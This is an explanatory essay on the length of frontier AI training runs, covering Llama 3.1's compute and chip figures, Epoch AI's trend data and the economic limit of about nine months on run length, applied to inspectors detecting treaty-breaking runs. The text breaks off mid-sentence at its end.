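# How long frontier AI training runs take and how far they can be shortened

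## What has to be estimated: compute, chips and days

A training run is the computation that turns data into a working AI model. For the largest models of their day, called frontier models, a run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. The length of a run matters to the companies that pay for it, and also to people who think about arms control for AI, because the chips are the part of the process that an inspector can find and count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme based on the physical footprint of large runs.

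Suppose governments have agreed to ban training runs above some size, and one of them moves a stock of chips from permitted work to a banned run. Whether inspectors catch it depends on how many days the run takes. Inspectors who come every three months can catch a run that takes a year, but will probably miss one that takes a week.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far smarter than humans. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a unit of computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but their thresholds make the question concrete.

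### What a run consists of

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish. The chips run the model on a batch of text, which is cut into word fragments called tokens, and measure how badly it predicted each next token. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and repeat this with the next batch, starting from the new weights.

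Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024 and is old by the standards of the field, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its engineering in unusual detail. Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens. For most of the run, each update of the weights used 16 million tokens. At the speeds Meta reports, one update took about six seconds, and Meta scheduled 1.2 million updates.

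That long computation is pretraining. It produces a model that has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not follow instructions. Post-training is everything that comes after, and it makes the model usable as an assistant or agent. Meta's engineers put Llama through six rounds of it. In each round, people compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, and the engineers adjusted the model using the preferred answers and worked examples. This took little compute, with a stage of fine-tuning on examples running for about 9,000 updates. Meta deliberately chose a simple recipe over more elaborate reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, so Llama is a poor guide to how much compute post-training takes for a developer who relies on that method.

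A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Training a model like Llama takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token. With 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta gives for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, some thirteen times the size of Llama's. Larger runs may exist, since many developers publish nothing that would let outsiders work out the figure.

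### The formula, and Llama as a test of it

If the chips do a fixed amount of work per second, the length of a run is a division:

run length = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can theoretically perform. The usual benchmark is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates it at 989 trillion FLOP per second (about 10^15) for 16-bit numbers. Because countries and companies own a mixture of chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100e.

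An estimate of run length will be wrong by a factor of two if it combines an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with its utilisation on 16-bit numbers, or the reverse. The chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI now computes H100e from the 8-bit speed because it says large developers commonly train that way. This choice rarely changes the exchange rate between two kinds of chip, because most chips speed up in the same proportion as the format shrinks.

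Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory or waiting for results from other chips. Meta's engineers measured between 38% and 43% at 16-bit precision. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the chips gave a little less than double the speed. The loss is small at this scale, but it shows that utilisation depends partly on the number of chips. An estimate that multiplies the chips by ten and keeps utilisation at 40% therefore needs to justify that figure.

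Meta's Llama training run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and used up to 16,384 H100s, and 40% is a fair middle value for utilisation. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, roughly 16,000 chips deliver 6.4×10^18 FLOP per second. The run would therefore take 5.9 million seconds, or about 69 days.

The actual run probably took longer than this estimate. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, which is 78 days if all 16,384 chips worked throughout, and Epoch AI's table of training times lists 89 days. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* is closer to the estimate, describing the run as around 16,000 chips for around two months. Meta's paper doesn't give the total length of the run, and the 54 days it mentions are only the period over which the engineers counted breakdowns.

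Interruptions explain most of the gap between 69 and 78 days. In those 54 days the run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, mostly because of faulty hardware. All the chips work in lockstep, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Even with nearly all the recoveries automated, Meta's engineers report only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. The measured 38–43% applies only while the chips are running, so the 69-day estimate leaves out the time lost to interruptions. Dividing it by 0.9 to account for that time gives about 76 days.

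The remaining gap, from 78 days to 89, may come from the stage on 8,192 chips. If Meta trained for about three weeks on those and the rest of the time on the full set, the chip-hours and the 89 days would both be right, but this is a guess. Either way, about two and a half to three months is a better estimate for this run than two months, and 35% utilisation is a better assumption than 40% for estimating calendar days with breakdowns included.

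With accurate inputs, the formula predicts the length of a real run to within perhaps 20%. Most of the inputs for a secret run will be much less certain than that. On Meta's 16,384 chips at 40% utilization, a run would cross the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 43 hours, while one the size of Grok 4 would need nearly two and a half years. Their draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and five years to reach 10^24, which suggests why the limit is so low.

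The two most doubtful inputs are utilisation and the FLOP total. In their estimates for training runs on newer Nvidia chips, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in the 8-bit format. At that rate, an H100 would do about two and a half times as much useful work per second as Meta's did, and Llama's 69 days would shrink to 27. A treaty can specify a FLOP total, but a state that breaks the treaty presumably wants a model with certain capabilities, and the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that this fall, known as algorithmic progress, is about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. If the threefold figure is right, a run that matched Llama a year later would need a third of the compute and take 23 days on the same chips.

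### When the clock starts and stops

A finished run is not yet a usable model, and a state does not begin the run on the day it gets hold of the chips. The quantity that matters to an inspector is therefore longer than the run:

time to completion = preparation + main run + post-training

The clock starts when the state diverts the chips from permitted or monitored use, and stops when the state has a finished model it can use for its intended purpose. Nuclear inspectors use a similar measure, the time a state would need to turn material it already holds into a weapon. The main run is the pretraining computation that the formula describes.

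Preparation time includes only work that has to happen after the diversion, which means moving the chips, wiring them together and getting a large job to run stably on them. Writing the software and collecting text mostly don't count, because a state can do both beforehand without the diverted chips. Some trial runs can also be done early. Meta's engineers trained a series of small models to choose the size of Llama, using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP for each, which is within the range that the Scher draft leaves unmonitored. A patient state could therefore finish much of the groundwork before the diversion. This matters most for covert diversion, where a state secretly moves chips while appearing to comply. A state that openly abandons the agreement has less reason to stretch out its preparations and can use all its chips at once.

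The end point of a training run is less definite than it looks in the formula, because it depends on what the developer wants. A polite general assistant needs all of post-training, including the safety work, whereas a state seeking one military or scientific capability could skip much of it.

The default case assumes that the state starts without the weights of any model near the prohibited level. A state that had such weights could finish far sooner, because it could skip the main run and go straight to further training. Assuming that the state lacks them is a strong assumption. Shavit notes that once a model exists, its owner or a thief can copy the weights undetectably, and his monitoring scheme does not cover the fine-tuning of existing models.

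The default case makes sense only if "the prohibited level" means something clearly better than the best model that a state can download or steal. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but they estimate DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24, and anyone can download the weights of both. Every state therefore already has access to weights beyond that limit, and a ban on new runs cannot take them back. The default case is plausible for a limit set at the frontier, provided that developers guard their weights well.

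### Actual, profitable and shortest possible length

People who ask how long training takes may want to know any of three things, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 days for Grok 3. These similar times reflect how developers have chosen to use their growing stocks of chips, rather than a fixed training time for frontier models. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B in about the same time, so xAI used about nine times the effective computing power.

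Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense for a company, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later would overtake one who started early. This limit assumes that a developer gains by waiting, which may not be true of a state breaching a treaty. If the treaty has slowed progress everywhere else, the state may gain nothing by waiting and could rationally run a small hidden cluster for two years.

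The third length is the shortest a run could be if it used every available chip. The formula alone is a bad guide to this because it sets no minimum. With a thousand times as many chips, it would put Llama's run at about 100 minutes. Nobody could train it that fast, because each of the million or so updates has to wait for the one before, larger batches help only up to a point, and signals take time to travel between chips. A state in a hurry and the inspectors monitoring it care about this minimum and hardly at all about the other two lengths. Past runs are also least informative about the minimum, because the companies that did them were not trying to finish before treaty inspectors could act.

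## How long frontier training runs have lasted

The largest language models took a few weeks to train in 2020 and about three months by 2023. The few later frontier runs with a known or estimated length have also taken close to three months.

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly frontier training runs were getting longer. Its researchers used 38 language models that were released after 2020, ranked among the five largest by compute at publication, and had an estimated training time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, doubling about every two years.

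The 90% interval around that factor is 1.3 to 1.5. The researchers calculated it by randomly resampling the same 38 models many times, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitting the line each time. This accounts for chance in which models are in the dataset. The real uncertainty is wider, because some training times may be wrong and the dataset leaves out models whose training times only the developer knows.

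Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI split compute into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the training time, and fitted a trend to each. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, their speed 1.41x and training time 1.53x. Because the three multiply together, their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which are 0.52, 0.34 and 0.43. Training time contributes 0.43 out of 1.29, or 33%. The 1.53x is higher than the 1.4x above because the two analyses use different samples and starting years, but its range of 1.37x to 1.71x includes 1.4x. The other two thirds of the growth came from more and faster chips, which developers mostly used to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner.

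Training runs have lengthened more slowly in a broader sample. Epoch AI also tracks "notable" models of every kind, including highly cited, widely used and historically important ones. Many of these are image classifiers or game-playing models that nobody tried to make large. Emberson (2024), *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, covers this group, and Epoch AI now estimates that its training times have grown 1.2x a year since 2010. An Epoch AI researcher earlier put the growth at about 30% a year over a decade, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. The post itself found no relation between year and training time in its data, although the longest run of each year did tend to get longer.

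Over five years, growth of 1.2x a year makes runs 2.5 times as long, and growth of 1.4x a year makes them more than five times as long. The frontier figure is the better guide here because a run that breaks a treaty would be large.

### Individual runs

Most of the lengths in the table below come from Epoch AI, whose list ends in July 2025 and does not separate lengths that developers published from estimates. The lengths of two 2026 runs, neither of them a frontier run, come from the developers. One run produced Trinity Large, an open model from the American start-up Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes its training, and The Decoder reports the company's figure of 33 days. The other run produced a much smaller model, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists every phase of its training.

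The table's H100e figures are the number of H100s that would deliver each run's compute in the same number of days at 40% utilisation. They are not the chips that the developers used, and GPT-3 came out before the H100 existed. The method gives about 12,000 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which actually used 16,384, and the other figures may be too low by a similar margin.

| Run (developer) | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Days | Chips | Basis of the length |
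|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 15 | ≈600 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 | ≈1,100 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 3.7×10^23 | 117 | ≈90 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 | ≈6,400 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
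| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 180 | ≈600 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 | ≈14,500 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| MegaScale production run (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9×10^24 | 21 | ≈5,400 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 104 | ≈3,100 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
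| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | 92 | ≈5,700 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 | 16,384 H100 | Epoch AI; Meta disclosed chip-hours |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 | ≈110,000 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7×10^24 | 133 | ≈600 H100e | Epoch AI, disclosed or estimated |
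| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | ≈1.3×10^24 | 33 | 2,048 B300 | Disclosed, via The Decoder |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 5.5×10^22 | 23 | up to 512 A100 | Disclosed in *EngGPT2*; pretraining only |

The compute for Trinity Large is an estimate based on the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, and the team trained it on 17 trillion tokens. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Google used more chips for Gemini Ultra than Meta did for Llama but never reported exactly how many.

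The six runs in the table that used more than 10^25 FLOP all lasted between 89 and 104 days, although the largest used about thirty times as much compute as the smallest. Much of the 1.4x-a-year trend therefore comes from the increase from GPT-3's 15 days to GPT-4's 95. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4x a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice its listed length.

Six runs is a small sample, and the similarity in their durations may partly reflect guesswork. An analyst who doesn't know how long a run took might reasonably assume three months, and a few such guesses would be enough to produce this pattern. Still, the table shows no sign that the largest runs were getting longer between 2023 and early 2025.

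### What a number of days includes

Epoch AI's database defines training time as elapsed time, so ten chips working for an hour count as one hour. The figure is meant to include every phase (pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning) but not the training of an earlier published model that the developer started from. This is close to what an inspector wants to know, but the records depend on what developers disclose, and many developers report only pretraining or give chip-hours instead of dates.

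Dividing a training run's chip-hours by the largest reported cluster tends to underestimate how long the run took. Pretraining EngGPT2 took roughly 235,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the team used at most 512 chips at once. With all 512 running continuously, it would have taken 19 days, but it took 23 because the team had fewer chips for part of the run.

After pretraining, the developers spent about 20 hours teaching the model to handle longer texts, 7 days on further training with 64 chips, and around 10 days on post-training with between 4 and 16 machines. If these stages followed one another, the whole process took about 41 days, including 18 after pretraining. Those 18 days used only about 7% of the chip-hours, so the developers could probably have shortened them a good deal by using more chips. On all 512 chips, at the same efficiency, the 7-day stage would have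 taken about a day.

Reported utilisation in the EngGPT2 run was 21% in pretraining and 8% in the 7-day stage, compared with the roughly 40% Meta measured on Llama. A team with less experience than Meta's, or with a model that is harder to run efficiently, may need twice as many chips to finish a run in the same time. This is another reason to distrust the chip counts implied in the table.

The split between pretraining and post-training matters more for frontier models, because developers have come to rely on post-training for much of a model's ability. In late 2026 OpenAI published a measure of pretraining quality for 13 of its models, based on how well each predicted the same held-out text before any post-training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years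 apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. OpenAI concedes that its text sample was small, so the comparison is rough. But if he is right, the pretraining time of a 2025 model covers only the part of training that had improved least, and is a poor guide to how long the whole process took.

Run lengths may have changed since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that pretraining loss has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The improvement could have come from longer runs, more chips, better data or better methods, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

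Reported training times usually leave out failed starts. Sirovatka and colleagues report that their initial runs of Trinity Large were unstable, with trouble in the part of the model that decides which weights handle each token, so they changed the method. They also trained on new machines and had recurring chip faults, which they reduced with software updates, spare machines and an alarm that went off if three minutes passed without a completed training step. The 33 days the company reports presumably cover only the successful run. For a state that has already diverted its chips, time lost on failed attempts matters as much as time spent on the successful one.

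Developers also change the hardware during a run. The team behind Trinity trained a smaller model, Trinity Mini, on 64 chips at first and 512 later. An outsider who multiplies the final number of chips by the total days will overstate the compute used in such a run. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports a claim by members of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, that OpenAI changed hardware partway through GPT-4's training and that this made the run longer. OpenAI has not published enough to check the claim, but it isn't implausible, since Epoch AI found four frontier models that developers had trained on more than one design of chip. Developers may also spread training over several sites, as with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of one data centre can be misleading too.

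Release dates are a poor substitute for training dates because, according to Epoch AI, weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. The 1.4x trend uses publication dates. A constant delay would shift every model equally and leave the trend's slope unchanged, but a delay that grew over the years would distort it slightly.

### Models with no published length

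Epoch AI has a training time for only 558 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 15%. The LessWrong post started with 746 training runs but kept only 95, mostly because nobody had recorded how long the others took. Its author also emailed many AI researchers to ask how they chose the length of a run. Many didn't reply, and many of those who did said they couldn't reveal that.

Coverage is better at the frontier but still incomplete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a draft analysis from 2025, used nearly the same selection rule as the 38-model study and found 42 models. Only 19 of them had estimates of both compute and training time, which is hard to reconcile with the 38 in the other study. Epoch AI may have added training times between the draft and the published version, in which case the 1.4x trend rests partly on those later estimates.

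Epoch AI lists no training time for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, or for any model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No developer appears to have stated a run length for any closed model released in 2026. The run lengths that are public for that year come from developers like Arcee AI, which publish their weights and have an interest in showing how they trained their models.

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose run lengths. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by thezvi that publishing the pretraining scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He said OpenAI published them anyway because shared safety measures were urgent. Run lengths would also be revealing, because a rival could estimate a run's compute from its length and a rough chip count.

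The missing models could bias the trend in either direction. Large companies in a hurry to release might train for less time than the developers who publish, who often have fewer chips. Or they might train for longer, if they now let reinforcement learning continue for months after pretraining. Without run lengths for the 2026 models, there is no good evidence for either guess, and extending the 1.4x trend to them would be rash.

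### Same compute, different length

Even a complete and accurate list would show only how long developers chose to train, given the chips they had. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used 3.8×10^24 FLOP and took 180 days. A run that ByteDance reported for MegaScale, its system for training on very large clusters, used 3.9×10^24 FLOP and took 21 days. Falcon-180B took more than eight times as long with almost the same amount of compute, so ByteDance must have applied about nine times as much effective computing power.

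Either length could be an estimate, but only a large error would explain the gap. Training times also differed widely for GPT-3 and BLOOM, which are about the same size. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, while BLOOM, an open model trained two years later by an international group of volunteers and researchers, took 117. Newer chips don't guarantee a shorter run. LG's EXAONE 4.0 used about as much compute as Google's PaLM had three years earlier, but took twice as long.

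The time a past run took is a weak guide to how long a state would need for a run of the same size. At Falcon's pace, a run would cross the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after about 47 days. At MegaScale's pace, it would take between five and six. A finished run shows that its length was achievable, so it sets an upper limit on the shortest possible time for that much compute, but not a lower limit. ByteDance, for example, might have been able to finish its run in ten days with more chips.

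Very long runs are possible too. Epoch AI lists 296 days for OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that learned to play a video game, and 272 days for DreamerV3, a 2023 game-playing system. DreamerV3 needed so little compute that a single H100 could have trained it in about a week. Its developers either had little reason to hurry or had other uses for faster chips.

The Epoch AI researcher who commented on the LessWrong post believed that developers decide how long to train mostly by weighing the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He nonetheless expected commercial runs to stay under roughly a year.

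## Why commercial runs are expected to stay under about a year

Commercial runs are expected to stay under about a year because a rival that starts later, with better chips and methods, could overtake a longer run. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a run can last before that happens.

Astronomers had already noticed the same thing about scientific computing. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take 41 months on current machines would then finish about three months sooner if the researcher waited a year and bought a faster computer. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months should start immediately, because the faster computer can't make up for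 the delay.

### The best day to start

Sevilla and colleagues imagine a developer with a fixed sum to spend on chips and a fixed deadline. The developer buys all the chips on one day, starts the run and trains until the deadline. Chips become more cost-effective at a steady yearly rate, g, so a later purchase gets more speed for the same money:

total FLOP = budget × speed per dollar on the starting day × time left until the deadline

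Suppose g is 0.3. Waiting a week then gets chips that are about 0.6% faster for the money. If two years remain, the week uses up about 1% of the training time, so the developer should start now. If five years remain, it uses up only 0.4%, so it is better to wait. Waiting pays for as long as the time left is more than 1/g years, and the run that fits in the most compute has a length of exactly

L = 1/g

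The best length for a training run doesn't depend on the deadline, provided the developer has at least that long. A developer aiming for 2030 should train for the same length of time as one aiming for 2035.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the cost-effectiveness of chips doubles every 2.46 years, or grows about 1.32x a year, so g is 0.28. The best run length is then 3.6 years, far longer than any real run.

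### Algorithms, budgets and chips added mid-run

Algorithms also improve while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate of this improvement from a study of image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for the same result fell 44-fold in seven years. Including this rate adds 0.54 to g and shortens the best run to 1.2 years. Their headline limit of 14 to 15 months comes from this scenario.

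Budgets were growing faster still. Compute in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months, much faster than better chips could explain. The researchers put the growth in spending at 1.03, so a developer who waits also has more money. With all three kinds of growth included, g is 1.85 and the best run lasts six and a half months.

| What improves with waiting | Can the developer add chips mid-run? | Longest worthwhile run |
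|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |

When only chips and budgets are growing, being able to add chips mid-run makes the limit on run length much longer. Suppose a developer has $1 billion now and will get another $2 billion next year. If it can't add chips to a run, starting now means training with only the first billion, while waiting triples the money. If it can add them, the extra $2 billion will buy the same chips on the same day whether or not the run has started. Only the first billion gains from waiting, because chips get cheaper. The growing budget therefore no longer affects the limit, which returns to 3.6 years.

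Algorithmic progress changes this result, because the developer has to settle the AI model's design at the start, and chips that arrive later still train that design. The more chips arrive late, the more the developer would have gained by waiting for a better design, so a growing budget does shorten the optimal run. Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out this case, and Sevilla and colleagues added it to their article in May 2026. The optimal length has no formula as simple as 1/g, but with their growth rates it is 10.2 months.

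The most complete scenario therefore gives a shorter limit than the 14 to 15 months still in the article's headline. The article also still gives 2.5 months as the lower end of its range, but that figure came from an error in budget growth. The corrected figure is 6.5 months.

Restarting training can bring large gains, as OpenAI found with its video-game system, OpenAI Five. The company kept changing the code and design during the ten months of training, then trained a new version from scratch with the finished code. The new version needed about a fifth as much training and won 98% of its games against the original.

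### The nine-month estimate

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer growth rates, 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chips:

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out budget growth because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run with some engineering effort. It included chip improvement because developers who buy chips give up the chance to buy better ones later.

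DeLorenzo's case suggests that leaving out budgets makes the limit too long. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training the largest models is growing 3.5x a year. Putting that figure and the growth rates from 2025 into his formula gives a limit of about six and a half months. This assumes that all of the growth in cost is spending on extra chips, but the limit changes by only a few weeks if part of the growth comes from longer runs.

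The limit is also far from sharp. With the 2025 growth rates and the same budget and deadline, a run of six months or a year would achieve about 94% of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of an 8.6-month run. A three-month run would achieve 67% and a two-year run 46%. Companies that train for three months therefore give up a third of the possible effective compute, which progress in chips and algorithms would make up in about three and a half months. That is a modest loss in exchange for releasing a model sooner, and it may partly explain why the largest runs have stayed near 90 days.

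Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. That date depends on run lengths continuing to grow 1.4x a year, but the largest runs did not grow that way between GPT-4 and Grok 3. If run lengths grew at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025, they would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028.

### Newer growth rates, and the runs of 2026

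Estimates of both growth rates have since risen. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. Raising this growth rate from 1.35x to 1.49x a year shortens the limit from 8.6 months to 8.0. Algorithmic progress affects the limit far more, and estimates of it range from 1.6x to 60x a year.

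The lowest estimate comes from a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the contest's records to estimate that the compute needed to train such a model has fallen about 1.6x a year since 2019 with data and model size held constant, or roughly 2.2x a year if better use of data is also counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between about 3x and 4x, including a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

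Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate algorithmic progress at 6x. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to measure how much capability extra compute adds, and counted any further gain by the best models as algorithmic progress. The estimate varies a lot with the Llama generation used, from 4x or 5x with the two older ones to 20x with Llama 3.1, and their overall range is 1x to 50x.

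Anson Ho, who also co-wrote the 2022 article, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. The highest figures, 16x to 60x, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, which also produced the draft treaty. The paper's best guess for the following year is 20x, with a range of 2x to 200x.

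The table shows what these estimates imply for the limit if chips improve 1.49x a year and budgets play no part.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Small-model contest, same data | 13.8 months |
| 2.2x | Small-model contest, counting better use of data | 10.1 months |
| 3x | Epoch AI's 2025 calculation | 8.0 months |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | 6.7 months |
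| 6x | Combined test scores | 5.5 months |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 4.4 months |
| 20x | Best guess for catching up | 3.5 months |

The catch-up figure measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level falls once somebody has reached it. It is the wrong figure for a company at the frontier, which is trying to reach a new level.

Ho's 10x is probably also too high for this purpose. He suspects that much of the recent progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. A developer can change the data partway through a run and use the latest methods in post-training, so it doesn't have to delay the run to get those gains. It benefits from waiting only when an improvement must be in place on the first day, such as a better model design.

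That makes the 1.6x estimate, which holds data constant, closer to the right measure. But it comes from tiny models, and some improvements matter much more at large scale. Ho cites an experimental study that estimated progress of 2.23x a year at 10^23 FLOP by extrapolating from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP. That rate would give a limit of about ten months. All this suggests nine months is still a reasonable middle estimate, though the true limit could easily be three or four months shorter or longer.

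No run lengths are public for frontier models trained in 2026, so they can't settle the question. If frontier runs had lengthened 1.4x a year since Grok 3, one finishing in autumn 2026 would take about five months, well under the nine-month limit but longer than the 4.4 months implied by Ho's estimate.

### Do developers behave this way?

In 2023 Sevilla's calculation was tested against the LessWrong post's data on 95 training runs. The longest run had taken 4,320 hours, or six months. That was longer than the shortest limit the calculation then gave, 5.4 months for a developer with growing budgets who can't add chips mid-run. The other limits were all nine months or more.

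OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 both trained for slightly longer than 8.6 months, but they were game-playing systems and not part of the race to build the largest language model.

Developers' chip choices fit the calculation much less well. If they had been weighing better chips against more time, they would have bought recent ones. The chips in the dataset were on average two and a half years old, or three years old in runs above 10^20 FLOP. Using chips two and a half years old roughly halved the computing speed developers got for their money. Runs that started later in the same year should also have been shorter and used better chips, but the post found no link between run length and chip quality except in 2016, which had four runs.

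The post also found that longer runs got far more compute per dollar. This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers could have gained by training for longer, because the post counted the full price of the chips as the cost of each run. A run that lasted twice as long therefore got twice as much compute for the same money.

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that chips improve in jumps, with a new generation every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a month usually means training on the same chips. Epoch AI's figures fit this pattern. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation took over. Members of EleutherAI told the author that these jumps are too unpredictable for researchers to plan around. The author was more than 95% confident that Sevilla's calculation didn't describe how developers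 had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it wouldn't in future.

Sevilla, the Epoch AI researcher who commented on the post, still thought the argument gave "a compelling upper bound". Developers who want to release early will choose shorter runs than those who only want the most compute for their money, which keeps runs below the limit.

His defence works for impatience but not for every way in which developers differ from the calculation. A company that will train on chips it already owns gains nothing by waiting for better ones, so with algorithms improving 3x a year, its limit would be 10.9 months instead of 8.6. A company that can adopt better algorithms partway through a run would have a longer limit still. The ceiling of about a year would probably hold in the first case. It could fail in the second, but only if moving a half-trained model to new methods takes few resources,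 and OpenAI Five suggests that it can take many.

Sevilla's prediction that runs would stay under about a year assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at recent rates. An international agreement to slow AI would aim to reduce those rates.

### What the limit means for a state that breaks an agreement

Sevilla and colleagues had competing companies in mind, so applying their calculation to a state that breaks an agreement is an inference. The calculation gives no minimum length for a run because it treats chips and days as interchangeable, so a shorter run is only more expensive. At the 2025 growth rates, a company could train for one month instead of 8.6 and reach the same effective compute by the same deadline if it spent about three and a half times as much. The calculation leaves out the technical obstacles to using ever more chips, which determine how fast a state in a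 hurry could finish.

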